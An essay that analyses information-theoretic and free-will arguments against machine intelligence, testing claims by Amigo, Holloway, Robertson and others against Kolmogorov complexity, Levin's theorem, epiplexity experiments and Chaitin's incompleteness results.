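# Free will, consciousness and the creation of information as grounds for denying machine intelligence

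## The argument and its premises

People have long argued that machines cannot be intelligent because they lack free will and consciousness. The modern form of the argument borrows from information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much information a message contains. On this view, a person who chooses freely adds information to the world, while a computer only transforms information that people have put into it. The intelligence behind the computer's output would therefore belong to people, however clever the output looks.

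Glauco Amigo's essay *Natural Intelligence Creates Information; AI Processes It* (October 2025) is probably the clearest recent statement of this position. Amigo, an engineer, published it on Mind Matters, a site of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, whose editors profess "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism".

### Amigo's essay

For Amigo, a high IQ, a good memory and fast calculation are only a small part of intelligence. Its distinguishing feature is "the capacity to choose well for reasons and ends". A free act expresses intelligence, but an act brought about by someone else's manipulation does not.

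Amigo then measures the information that a choice produces. Choosing between two equally likely options produces one bit, and choosing among eight produces three. This is Shannon information, which measures how improbable a message is, regardless of its meaning. A message x with probability P(x) carries −log₂ P(x) bits. For the main argument, though, Amigo switches to algorithmic information, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a very small K because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

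Amigo then argues that choices get their meaning from purposes and form plans, which turn a starting situation C into an outcome O. The least information needed to do this is K(O|C), the length of the shortest program that outputs O given C. Amigo says purposeful choice "writes the 'program'", meaning that a person who acts for a purpose supplies at least this much information, perhaps in a wasteful form.

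Amigo then makes two claims: natural intelligence creates algorithmic information, and artificial intelligence does not. He supports the claim about machines mathematically. A program exists before anyone runs it, so its output can contain no more information than the program and its inputs, up to a constant that depends on the program. He has no theorem for the claim about people, and he acknowledges that if prior physical states determine everything we do, human choices add no information either. The contrast therefore holds only if people have what philosophers call libertarian free will, the power to make choices that prior states do not determine and that are the agent's own rather than chance. Amigo gives no argument that people have this power, but by the end of the essay he drops the condition and writes that human intelligence creates information through free decisions.

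He concludes that computation alone will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in the human sense". AGI means roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability. He allows that computation may well reach AGI under a definition that leaves out free choice.

### What a language model does

A computation transforms an input into an output step by step, by fixed rules. The standard model, which Alan Turing gave in 1936, is a machine that reads a tape one symbol at a time and follows a finite table of rules for what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. To add one to a binary number, the machine starts at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 into 1100, which is eleven into twelve, though no part of the machine understands what a number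 is. A machine that also uses random bits is still performing a computation.

A language model, the core of most current AI systems, is a very large computation of this kind. In *Why machines do not understand*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2023) reasonably describe it as "a gigantically long equation". The equation contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

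Training sets the parameters. Suppose the text is "the train leaves at noon", and after "at" the model gives "noon" a probability of one in eight. The error, or loss, is −log₂ of that probability, which is three bits. This is Shannon's formula again, so reducing the loss means giving real text a higher probability. An optimisation procedure calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to more text. After enough of this, the model may give "noon" a probability of one in two, a loss of one bit, without anyone having written a rule about trains. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as code that runs correctly.

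A user runs the finished model by supplying some text, called the prompt. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks a token and appends it, and the whole calculation repeats on the longer text.

In their earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith say that even statistical models behave deterministically once trained and deployed. That is true of the token probabilities, since the same prompt and parameters give, in principle, the same list. If the software always picks the most likely token, the text is fixed too. More often it picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The random numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed rule that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long run of digits that look random. Reusing the seed produces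 the same digits. A 64-bit seed can therefore add only about 64 bits of algorithmic information to a text of any length, whereas a physical source of noise could keep adding more. Chance also plays a part in training, where it usually sets the initial parameters and the order of the texts.

Amigo lists random seeds and sampling among the channels through which novelty enters an AI system, along with training data, prompts, sensor readings and the designers' choice of objectives. He grants that randomness can raise K(x), but argues that such novelty comes from the random input and not from an agent's reasons.

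### The premises, and who holds them

Amigo's essay is one piece of a wider argument, which in full runs as follows.

1. Intelligence requires choosing freely for a purpose.
2. Such choice creates information.
3. Computation cannot create information.
4. Machines have neither free will nor consciousness.
5. So machines can neither take context into account nor originate anything.
6. So machines are not intelligent.

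"Context" here means the facts outside a message or task that determine what it means or what someone should do about it. To "originate" is to produce something new for which the producer, rather than its makers or inputs, deserves the credit.

Amigo states the first three premises and denies that machines have free will, but he never mentions consciousness. He treats context as something people give the machine, along with rules and data, so the claim that machines cannot take context into account is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to him. Douglas Robertson had already linked free will to the creation of information in 1999. Eric Holloway, in Mind Matters' *Artificial intelligence is impossible* (2018), reaches the same conclusion about machines without mentioning free will or consciousness. He holds that human minds create mutual information, the amount by which knowing one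 thing reduces our uncertainty about another. A road sign at a fork has mutual information, unlike a string of coin tosses. Holloway holds that no mixture of rules and chance can increase it.

Federico Faggin, one of the inventors of the microprocessor, argues from consciousness. In *Is it possible to make a conscious computer?* (2021), he notes that a computer with sensors can detect the molecules a rose gives off, match the pattern and print the word "rose", but a person also smells the rose. He defines consciousness as the capacity to know the meaning of certain symbols, so on his view a computer knows nothing. One could add that a machine that grasps no meanings cannot grasp what a situation calls for, which would supply the missing step about context. In *Hard Problem and Free Will* (2020), Faggin and the physicist D'Ariano build consciousness and free will into a theory of quantum information.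 Yet Faggin's view does not fully support the conclusion that machines lack intelligence. In an excerpt from his later book, published in IONS's *Explore Federico Faggin’s New Book Irreducible* (2024), he writes that free will and creativity come only from consciousness, but he also credits machines with an "immense mechanical intelligence, beyond the reach of the human brain".

The oldest branch of the argument draws on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. Mallett (2025), in a popular account titled *Is Artificial Intelligence Impossible?*, reports Aquinas's view that every intellect has a free will. An intellect without one would be like an eye without a lid, taking everything in and judging none of it. Mallett thinks this describes AI rather well. His evidence is anecdotal. An AI-generated answer, which relied on a Quora contributor, told him that Aquinas considered God's existence self-evident,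 the opposite of what Aquinas wrote. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, works in the same tradition but does not base his argument on free will. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, join them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that a computer responds only to the physical shape of its symbols, not to their meaning.

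Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. They also say that machines will never have a will or consciousness, but their main argument doesn't depend on this. To build an AGI, they reason, engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, and they hold that nobody can build such a model for a complex system. They mean that AGI is mathematically impossible and always will be, and they extend the claim to machines with the general intelligence of a crow. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that emulating the brain is the only way to build an AGI. They defend this assumption at length, but someone who doubts it can accept everything they say about complex systems and still expect a machine that does a person's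 intellectual work by other means.

These authors agree that machines are not intelligent, but on little else. The premises are also not connected quite as the list suggests. If intelligence requires free choice and machines have no free choice, then machines are not intelligent, and this conclusion needs no premise about information. The information premises can support the claim that machines lack free will, which is otherwise merely asserted. If every free choice creates information and no computation does, then no computation is a free choice. That seems the most charitable way to read Amigo.

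On this reading, the argument requires an AI system to be only a computation, and Holloway explicitly claims that every form of AI reduces to a Turing machine. The argument also requires "information" to mean the same thing in both premises, which it may not. Amigo argues about algorithmic information, Holloway (2018) about mutual information, and Holloway (2023), in *Can AI Create its Own Information?*, about Shannon entropy, the average Shannon information of a source. A coin toss adds to some of these quantities and not to others. A theorem about one of them does not support a premise about another without an argument connecting the two.

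### Ability and credit

Suppose a mathematician gives a program a set of axioms and a conjecture that no one has been able to prove for decades. The program applies the rules of logic to the axioms and prints a proof after a week.

A machine can produce a proof that no human being had, and anyone can confirm this ability by checking the proof's lines. The credit for finding the proof might belong to the program, the programmer who designed the search, or the mathematician who saw that the conjecture was worth a week of computing, and checking the lines doesn't settle which. One can also admire the proof and still agree with Landgrebe and Smith, who remark that nobody, to their knowledge, has ever suggested that a theorem prover understands the formulae it works on.

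Even if the claim that computation cannot create information is true, the machine may still produce the proof. Amigo accepts that a computation can "rearrange, compress, or surface structure", and a proof is structure that was implicit in the axioms. The claim might support the view that the machine deserves no credit for the proof, but then the same question arises for a human mathematician who starts from the same axioms.

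Defenders of the argument often move between claims about credit and claims about ability without saying so. Holloway does this within a few lines of his 2023 essay. He starts from a limit on the entropy that a trained model can output and infers that AI is "forever indebted to human content creators", which is a claim about credit. He then concludes that AI will never take over from human creativity, which is a prediction about ability. But being indebted to others does not limit what one can do. Every mathematician owes something to Euclid, for example, and many have proved things he could not.

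In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski retells a story from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk. Tesla's software kept failing on one stretch of road in Los Angeles until the engineers had lane markers painted there, after which the car drove itself through. Dembski says that the success was "not to AI's credit", and he has a point, which is partly about ability, since the car still could not drive the road as human drivers found it. He does count chess programs as a success for AI, because they beat people at people's own game. But these points do not establish the essay's much stronger thesis, that AGI is "inherently unattainable". An article from the Society of Catholic Scientists combines claims about what AI can do with claims about what it can be, listing things that AI "cannot do and cannot be". The features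 of minds it names are felt qualities, a unified consciousness and the capacity of thoughts to be about something. All of them concern what a machine is, and it would take a further argument to show that some task is impossible without them.

Evidence affects the two kinds of claim differently. Landgrebe and Smith make a claim about ability, so a machine that did what they call impossible would refute them. Feser compares AI to stage magic, where better tricks make a better illusion but never become sorcery. On his account, more data or a better algorithm would give only "a more convincing simulation", so no performance could count against him. Amigo calls human-like AGI unattainable, which sounds like a claim about ability, but he also says that if a machine derived relativity or solved quantum gravity, he would find it astonishing and would not change his mind.

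## Information: what computation can and cannot add

Whether a computation can create information depends on which quantity "information" refers to. Amigo and Holloway use three quantities between them, and mathematicians have proved a conservation theorem for each. A machine can still increase one of these by tossing a coin and another by switching on a camera, so it matters which theorem is applied to which claim.

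### Three measures

The Shannon information of a message x, −log₂ P(x), depends on the probability model used to assign P(x). So does the entropy H(X), which is the average information over a source's messages. If a desert weather station reports "dry" on 99 days in 100 and "rain" on the other, then "dry" carries about 0.014 bits, "rain" about 6.6, and the average report about 0.08. Someone who knew that a storm was coming would use a different model, under which "rain" would carry almost no information. Shannon information also doesn't measure pattern. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that a fair coin is as likely to produce a row of 1s as any particular irregular string of the same length, so both carry the same Shannon information.

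Algorithmic information needs no probabilities and belongs to the individual string:

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer and |p| is the length in bits of the program p. Switching to another computer changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two programming languages.

Almost all strings have a K close to their own length, because short programs are scarce. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can shrink by more than ten bits. Yet nobody can prove that a particular long string is incompressible. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that any given formal system has a limit L, and that the system cannot prove that K(x) is greater than L for any specific x. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Compressing a text gives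 an upper bound on its K, but no one can prove a large lower bound, so no one can prove that a particular poem or plan contains a great deal of algorithmic information, whoever or whatever wrote it.

Mutual information measures what two things have in common. In Shannon's theory it is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

which is the uncertainty about the two taken separately, less the uncertainty about the pair. Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), uses the same formula for individual strings, with K in place of H:

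I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

Two independent records of a million coin tosses each have a K of about a million bits, and together they have a K of about two million, so they share almost no information. A record and its photocopy also have a K of about a million bits each, but one program of about that length can print both, so they share about a million bits.

### The conservation theorems

The data processing inequality covers Shannon's measure. Let W be the number on a car's licence plate, X a blurred photograph of it, and Y whatever a program produces from the photograph. Then

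I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Sharpening the picture may make the number easier to read, but it cannot restore a digit that the blur has wiped out. A program given data on which plates are common will guess better, but those data count as part of the input. The inequality holds even if the program uses random numbers. A simpler result, about entropy alone, is that H(f(X)) ≤ H(X) for any fixed rule f.

For algorithmic information the corresponding theorem is

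K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

The theorem holds because a program can print f(x) by running the shortest program for x and feeding the result to the shortest program for f. The constant c covers the length of the instructions that join them. Amigo's claim about machines is based on this theorem.

Levin's theorem concerns algorithmic mutual information and has two parts. The deterministic part is that I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c, where c depends on the rule f but not on x or y. The second part allows for chance. Suppose a random process with no access to y produces extra data z. Then the average of 2 to the power I((x,z):y) is at most a constant times 2 to the power I(x:y). The probability of gaining k bits about y, beyond the constant, is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ. Levin gives the illustration that "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime". Similarly, a program that guesses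 a 20-bit security code by tossing coins will get it right about once in a million runs, and in the other runs it will gain almost no information about the code.

These theorems describe what happens to data a process already has, and none of them prevents the process from gathering more.

### Digits, steps and coins

The first million digits of π have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity (K), because a short program can print them and specifying where to stop adds at most about 20 bits. Encoding them as if they were random would take about 3.3 million bits, and they would pass most statistical tests for randomness.

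The same reasoning covers any computation that takes in nothing from outside. The program p and the number of steps t determine the machine's state, so "run p for t steps" fully describes it. This description is about |p| + log₂ t bits long, plus a little to mark where p ends and t begins. A computer that performs a billion steps per second takes about 32 years to run 10¹⁸ steps, and those steps add at most about 60 bits. (Exactly 10¹⁸ steps add fewer, because that number has a short description.) Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, make the same calculation for a program that keeps refining its predictions, and conclude that it can gain substantial information this way only after "an unfathomable amount of time".

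Sixty coin tosses also add about 60 bits to K, and they take a couple of minutes. So a machine with a physical source of noise can raise K as fast as the noise arrives. Amigo grants this and replies that the novelty comes from the noise and not from reasons. That is fair, but it means that the theorem on K rules out new information only for computation without chance, and that a rise in K is not a sign of thought. A page of random letters has a higher K than any page of Shakespeare of the same length.

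### Holloway's argument from Levin's theorem

Holloway recognizes this problem. In his Mind Matters essay, he imagines paying for a lecture in which the speaker spends the whole session tossing a coin and calling out the results. The speaker could truthfully claim to have provided a lot of Shannon information, but Holloway would still want a refund. He therefore uses mutual information instead, which a coin does not supply.

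He argues that a Turing machine can only do random and deterministic processing, which by Levin's theorem cannot increase mutual information. Human minds do create mutual information, he claims, as when someone designs a road sign, so he concludes that no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

Mutual information is always information about something, though, and the argument leaves out what. Levin's theorem concerns a process that works on x without further access to y. For the road sign, y is the layout of the roads, such as whether the town lies to the left or to the right. Until the designer checks a map or drives down the road, she has no information about this and can do no better than chance. Once she finds that the town is on the left, she paints an arrow, and the one bit on the sign comes from the road. A machine with a camera could get the same bit by driving down the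 road and reading the town's name at the end, and then print the same arrow. Neither case conflicts with Levin's theorem, because y was an input in both.

Holloway might answer that the designer still created something, because the board was blank and now shares a bit with the road. That is true, but a printer does the same whenever it copies a page. A better example for him would be a designer who names a new street "Larch Lane" and puts the name on both the sign and the map, which then share information that neither had before. But machines do this too. When one computer generates a random 256-bit key and sends a copy to another, their memories share 256 bits that existed nowhere before. Levin's theorem doesn't apply, because the process wrote to both memories.

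Holloway also says of the sign that "you understood what the sign was meant to convey", which suggests that his real concern is meaning. Mutual information doesn't measure that either. A tree's rings carry information about past rainfall, though nobody meant anything by them. To show that machines cannot create meaning, Holloway needs an argument other than Levin's theorem.

A language model whose only inputs are its training data and a prompt cannot end up with more information about this morning's traffic than those two contain, except by luck. More computing will not change that, but the model could get the missing information from a camera or a live traffic feed.

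### Amigo's change of measure

Amigo's essay changes its measure of information twice. He measures a single choice in Shannon bits, then uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, to describe what machines cannot do. To measure what purposeful action achieves in getting from circumstances C to an outcome O, he uses the conditional complexity K(O|C).

Shannon information can be replaced by K for a long series of choices generated by a simple, known probability distribution, because the average K of the series comes close to its entropy. This doesn't work for a single choice. Picking one option out of eight involves at most three bits, and the theorem on K contains an unspecified constant that would be many times larger, so the theorem sets no limit on a machine that makes such a choice.

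The move to K(O|C) causes more problems. Suppose a woman with a nut allergy eats out a thousand times, each time from a menu of eight dishes, and always orders the only one without nuts. A waiter who knows nothing about her might treat all eight dishes as equally likely, and on his model her orders carry 3,000 bits. But if C includes the menus and the allergy, a short program that picks the nut-free dish from each menu generates the whole list of orders, so K(O|C) is close to zero. If she had no allergy and ordered on a whim each time, K(O|C) could be about 3,000 bits. Arbitrary choices therefore add more information than choices made for a compelling reason, which fits badly with Amigo's view that intelligence is the capacity to choose well for reasons.

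Amigo could reply that C should include only the outside circumstances. The woman's allergy and her wish to stay well would then be information that she brings to the restaurant. This way of counting is consistent, but a machine's stored program brings information to a situation in the same way, and K(O|C) is the same number whatever gets from C to O. To separate the two cases, Amigo has to say that the woman's ends are her own in a way that the machine's program is not its own. That is a claim about free will, and K(O|C) does not support it.

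### Structure that a limited observer can learn

All the measures so far assume an observer with unlimited computing power. The millionth digit of π gives such an observer no new information, because the definition of π determines it, but real observers have to compute it. Finzi and colleagues argue that this assumption of unlimited computing power explains why the conservation theorems seem to conflict with practice, in which mathematicians learn new things from old axioms and language models improve by training on text that other models generated.

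Their alternative is a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. The observer has a time limit T and wants the shortest description of some data X. The description has two parts: a program P, which assigns probabilities to the possible data and must run within the time limit, and the extra bits needed to pick out the actual data once one has P. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

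|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E denotes the average over X. The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X), and measures the structure that the observer can find. The other term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), and measures what still looks random. Coin tosses have a high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("all strings are equally likely") already says everything useful about them. For a string like 010101… both numbers are small. English text needs a long program, since a good predictor has to contain spelling, grammar and a fair number of facts.

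On this measure, a fixed rule can create information, though the clearest case is an unimpressive kind of information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of k random bits into a string of n bits that no feasible procedure can tell from coin tosses, except with a tiny advantage ε. ("Feasible" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of k.) The Shannon entropy of the output is only k. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a feasible observer the entropy is nearly the full n bits:

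n − 2 − nε < H(output) ≤ n + c

The epiplexity is at most c + nε, which is tiny. If the seed has 256 bits and the output a million, an observer with unlimited computation faces 256 bits of uncertainty, and one limited to feasible computation faces close to a million. The generator's output therefore contains a lot of apparent noise but almost no structure to learn. The result assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved, though much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

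To look for structure, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, and at every step a rule sets each cell's new value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits are enough to name one. The researchers compared three rules. For each, they filled rows of 64 cells at random, ran the rule for 48 steps, and trained language models on 100 million tokens of this data to predict the final row from the starting row.

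- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so the pattern just slides along the row while the 0s and 1s swap at each step. The models learned this almost at once, and both entropy and epiplexity were low.
- Rule 30 produces apparent chaos. The models made no progress, however long they trained. Entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was absent.
- Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. The models' predictions kept improving slowly with more computing, which gave a high epiplexity and a moderate entropy.

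The classical measure does not distinguish between these rules. Given the starting row, a program needs only the rule's number and the number 48 to produce the final row, so K(O|C) is a few bits for every rule. Differences appear only for an observer who cannot simply run the rule.

The measured values are rough. Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity from neural networks. One method, which they acknowledge is a heuristic, adds up how far a model's loss during training exceeded its final loss. A stricter method usually gives values several times smaller but tends to rank datasets in much the same order. The contrast between the three rules is already visible in the training curves, so it doesn't depend on which method is used.

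A second experiment tested rule 54 with stronger observers, and its result matters more for the question of creation. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could work through the intermediate rows one at a time. With little computing available, the direct approach did better, and its epiplexity rose as it improved, probably because the models were learning about more types of moving pattern and how they collide. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step approach suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because those models had found the simple rule itself and had enough computing to run it. The structure that the direct models learned did help with prediction, but it was useful only to an observer without enough time to apply the rule. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be unusual, and think that with ordinary data more computing generally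 uncovers more structure.

They also found that a model can learn a method that the process generating its data never used. A short program made up a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, and used it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. It then deleted part of the table and gave the model the rest, along with the sequence. To predict well, the model had to work out the missing probabilities from the symbols it had seen so far, and its final loss matched that of a predictor that did exactly this. The program had the whole table, so it did not have to infer anything. They compare this to a detective story, whose author can choose the murderer first, while a reader who wants to name the murderer early has to solve the crime. Such results count against the view that training can only reproduce the process that generated the data.

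### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Google DeepMind described in 2018, raises the same puzzle on a larger scale. It learned chess and other games without seeing any human games. It started with the rules and a learning algorithm, and played against itself until it was stronger than any person. The rules and the algorithm have short descriptions, but the trained network takes up megabytes.

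The theorem on K implies that AlphaZero's network contains hardly any more information than the code and any random numbers used to produce it. Finzi and colleagues think that saying AlphaZero learned little or nothing "is clearly missing the mark", and they conclude that what it gained was neither Shannon nor algorithmic information. They say that, for anyone with limited computing power, a description of the AlphaZero algorithm is different from the result of running it for thousands of hours on Google's specialised chips.

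Mutual information is no obstacle here either. The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, so anyone who has the rules already has all the information about good play, in the sense used in Levin's theorem. But they lack the time to extract it.

Either AlphaZero created information, in which case a computation can do so, or it didn't, in which case playing chess better than any human doesn't require creating information and the theorem puts no limit on that ability. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that chess is a special case, since people supplied the rules and decided what counts as winning. This limits how far the example extends, because few problems outside games and mathematics come with complete rules, but it doesn't restore the claim that computation adds nothing.

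### The ceiling on knowledge of the world

Epiplexity does not repeal the conservation theorems, and two other papers from 2026 insist on them. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version that they call "no information ex nihilo". Let q be all the background data a system can reach, such as the whole of today's web, and let x be some other data, such as next year's sports results. A program r, using q and as many coin tosses as it likes, writes out a string p, perhaps the code for a new prediction system. MI(p:x) is the number of bits by which p shortens the description of x for someone who already has q. Their theorem is that, on average over the coin tosses,

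MI(p:x) ≤ min(|r|, MI(r:x)) + a constant

So if r is 1,000 bits long, then on average p can hold at most about 1,000 bits of information about next year's results, and no more than r already held, which would normally be close to none. Running time makes no difference. From this they derive that no method can predict much better than the ideal way of using q unless its code already contains extra information about the answers.

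The theorem is more permissive than it may sound, because q includes everything that follows from the available data, however hard it is to find. In a footnote, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that "perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer", the neural network design behind language models, if he had had unlimited computing power. Someone in an earlier age could not have computed facts such as the readings of modern telescopes or the chaotic course of art and politics. Ebtekar and colleagues also apply the theorem to human engineers, assuming that all physical processes are computable.

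Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) start from the same ceiling in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. If M is some unknown mechanism in the world, D the observations, B the background knowledge and Y the output of any procedure that uses only D and B, then I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B). They also explain why this inequality settles little in practice. Suppose a file lists what is behind each of 1,024 doors, one of which hides a prize. The file contains all ten bits needed to locate the prize. A searcher with time to read half the entries gets 5.5 bits on average, and one who reads them all gets ten. The ceiling stays at ten bits, but the information the searcher can use increases with the work done. The same thing happens when AlphaZero trains, with the set of all possible chess games as the file.

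They then derive a limit on how much AI systems can improve by training on their own output, which some people expect to make them ever more capable. Let Q be the probabilities that a model assigns to texts, and R those of a successor trained only on the first model's text. The successor's expected loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R), where H(Q) is the entropy of Q and D measures how far R departs from Q. D is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. In practice the successor may be worse. If each generation adopts the frequencies it finds in N samples from the one before, the expected diversity of the output is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each time. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the diversity is expected to remain after 100 generations.

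A small amount of outside data can prevent this. In their simplest model, which ignores sampling error, outside data might make up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on. The system still converges on the outside data, even though the share falls towards zero. If the share falls faster, as a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the original error remains permanently.

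The outside influence need not be data. A program that plays itself at chess generates its own games, but the rules decide who won. A proof checker can reject a false proof however confident the model is, and a stopwatch can show whether rewritten code runs faster. Zenil and colleagues therefore don't regard AlphaZero as a counterexample, and they describe their thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". They rule out improvement by self-imitation alone. They think general self-improvement is harder than chess because the standard of success would itself have to improve along the way. This seems right, but it doesn't prove that general self-improvement is impossible. Their title is aimed at pure language models. They say some frontier systems are no longer purely statistical because they combine neural networks with symbolic methods. They consider these systems better candidates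 for building and testing explicit models of the world, though still limited.

The two papers differ on how close current systems come to the ceiling. The standard is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program, gives more weight to shorter ones, and cannot be carried out exactly by any computer. Ebtekar and colleagues see some evidence that frontier AI roughly approximates it. Zenil and colleagues report tests of 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits from a fixed class of programs. If a predictor gives a simple fallback code one tenth of the weight in its forecasts, it can never trail that code by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, the best model trailed the code by 4.5 bits and the median model by 36.5, both above that limit. This is strong evidence about these models, but they are probably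 much smaller than the leading ones.

### Which kind of creation the theorems rule out

The premise that computation cannot create information is therefore true in two senses. First, computation without chance cannot raise K by more than a small amount. Second, no computation can, except by luck, gain information about a part of the world from which it receives nothing. The work of Levin and of Ebtekar and colleagues supports the second claim, which is more important because it means that a machine cannot work out facts for which it has no evidence.

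In other senses the premise is false. Flipping a coin raises K. A shared random key creates mutual information between two computers. A fixed rule, such as rule 54, can produce structure that an observer with limited time has to learn. This last sense seems closest to what people usually mean by a mathematical discovery, since a theorem also follows from existing axioms. Whether machines make such discoveries is a matter of evidence, and the conservation theorems don't rule it out.

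The argument against machine intelligence works only if there is a sense of "create" in which people can create information and machines cannot. Observation and chance don't separate the two, because a machine can have a camera and a source of randomness. Defenders of the argument would have to show that a person can add information without relying on observation, chance or anything already in the brain, and no theorem about computation could show that.

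## Whether human minds escape the same limits

The conservation theorems are an argument against machine intelligence only if people are exempt from them. Several authors have argued that people are exempt. They usually draw their evidence from mathematics, because mathematicians can say exactly what certain machines cannot do.

Their arguments concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough for a computer to check any proof. A computer can therefore list every theorem of a system by trying all possible proofs in turn. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable. For example, such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

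### Chaitin's theorem and Robertson's argument

Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, proved a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem for algorithmic information, or complexity, K(x). If a formal system fits into N bits and proves only true statements about complexity, it cannot prove "K(x) > n" for any string x once n reaches N + c, where c is a constant that is the same for all such systems. Nearly all long strings have a complexity above that limit, so almost all of these unprovable statements are true.

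The proof adapts an old paradox about "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words", a phrase that defines the number in twelve. Chaitin imagines a program that lists the system's theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) > n", where n is at least the program's own length, then prints x and stops. A program of at most n bits would then have printed a string that supposedly needs more than n bits, so the search can never succeed. The limit is close to N because the program has to contain the axioms and is only slightly longer than they are.

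Tossing a coin is an easy way past this limit. Chaitin (1982) points out in *Gödel's Theorem and Information* that slightly more than N tosses will almost certainly produce a string so complex that the system cannot prove how complex it is. A person can confidently infer this from the probabilities, and a machine can reach the same conclusion by the same calculation.

New axioms can also raise the limit. Chaitin showed in 1974 that about n bits of axioms are enough to identify every string with a complexity of up to n. One such axiom gives the number of programs of up to n bits that eventually halt. A computer can run all these programs side by side until that many have halted, and the rest will never halt. The wait would be impractically long, so Chaitin recommends choosing new axioms much as physicists choose theories, for their usefulness and the evidence in their favour.

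In 1999, Robertson applied this result to people. He argued that formal operations cannot increase information, and that a new axiom must add information because it does not follow from the old ones. Mathematicians adopt new axioms, so he concluded that they create information, and he tied this ability to free will. *Information theory negates AI hopes?* (2005), a blog post that summarises his 2003 book *Phase Change*, quotes him comparing the conservation of information in computing to the conservation of energy in physics. The blogger suggests that intelligence therefore cannot emerge from computation, though perhaps the quality of information could improve while its quantity stayed the same.

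In 1982 Chaitin thanked two colleagues for making him realise that Gödel's theorem is no obstacle to a practical AI system based on formal logic.

### How much information an axiom adds

The second step in Robertson's argument is the weak one. A statement can be unprovable from some axioms and still contain almost no information beyond them. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But Gödel gave an explicit method for constructing the statement that the axioms are consistent, so a short program can generate it from them. Adding that statement as a new axiom therefore raises K by at most a constant.

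The program can then repeat the recipe on the enlarged system, which cannot prove its own consistency either. After a million rounds the program has a much stronger system, and specifying the number of rounds takes only about 20 bits. A machine can do all this without violating any conservation theorem.

Axioms with a small K can also yield a theorem with a large K. Ordinary arithmetic proves N = N for every number N, including a random number a million digits long, whose K is over three million bits. Chaitin wrote in 1982 that he would like to be able to say that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. That is false if a theorem's weight is its K. His theorem applies only to statements that a particular string is complex.

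Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, uses counterexamples to argue against a related reading, on which the limit in Chaitin's theorem depends on the information content of the axioms and so measures the system's strength. The length of the axioms is a poor guide to strength. Someone could add thousands of million-digit identities to a weak system's axioms without making anything new provable, whereas adding one short consistency statement would make new things provable. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, examines a more recent strategy for defending Chaitin's claims. Even a successful defence would not help Robertson much, because the consistency statements would still be new axioms that a machine can write.

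New axioms are easy to write, but it is difficult to choose true ones. Checking that an axiom causes no contradiction doesn't ensure that it is true. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so one can add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. A machine that settled every undecided statement by coin toss would soon accept falsehoods.

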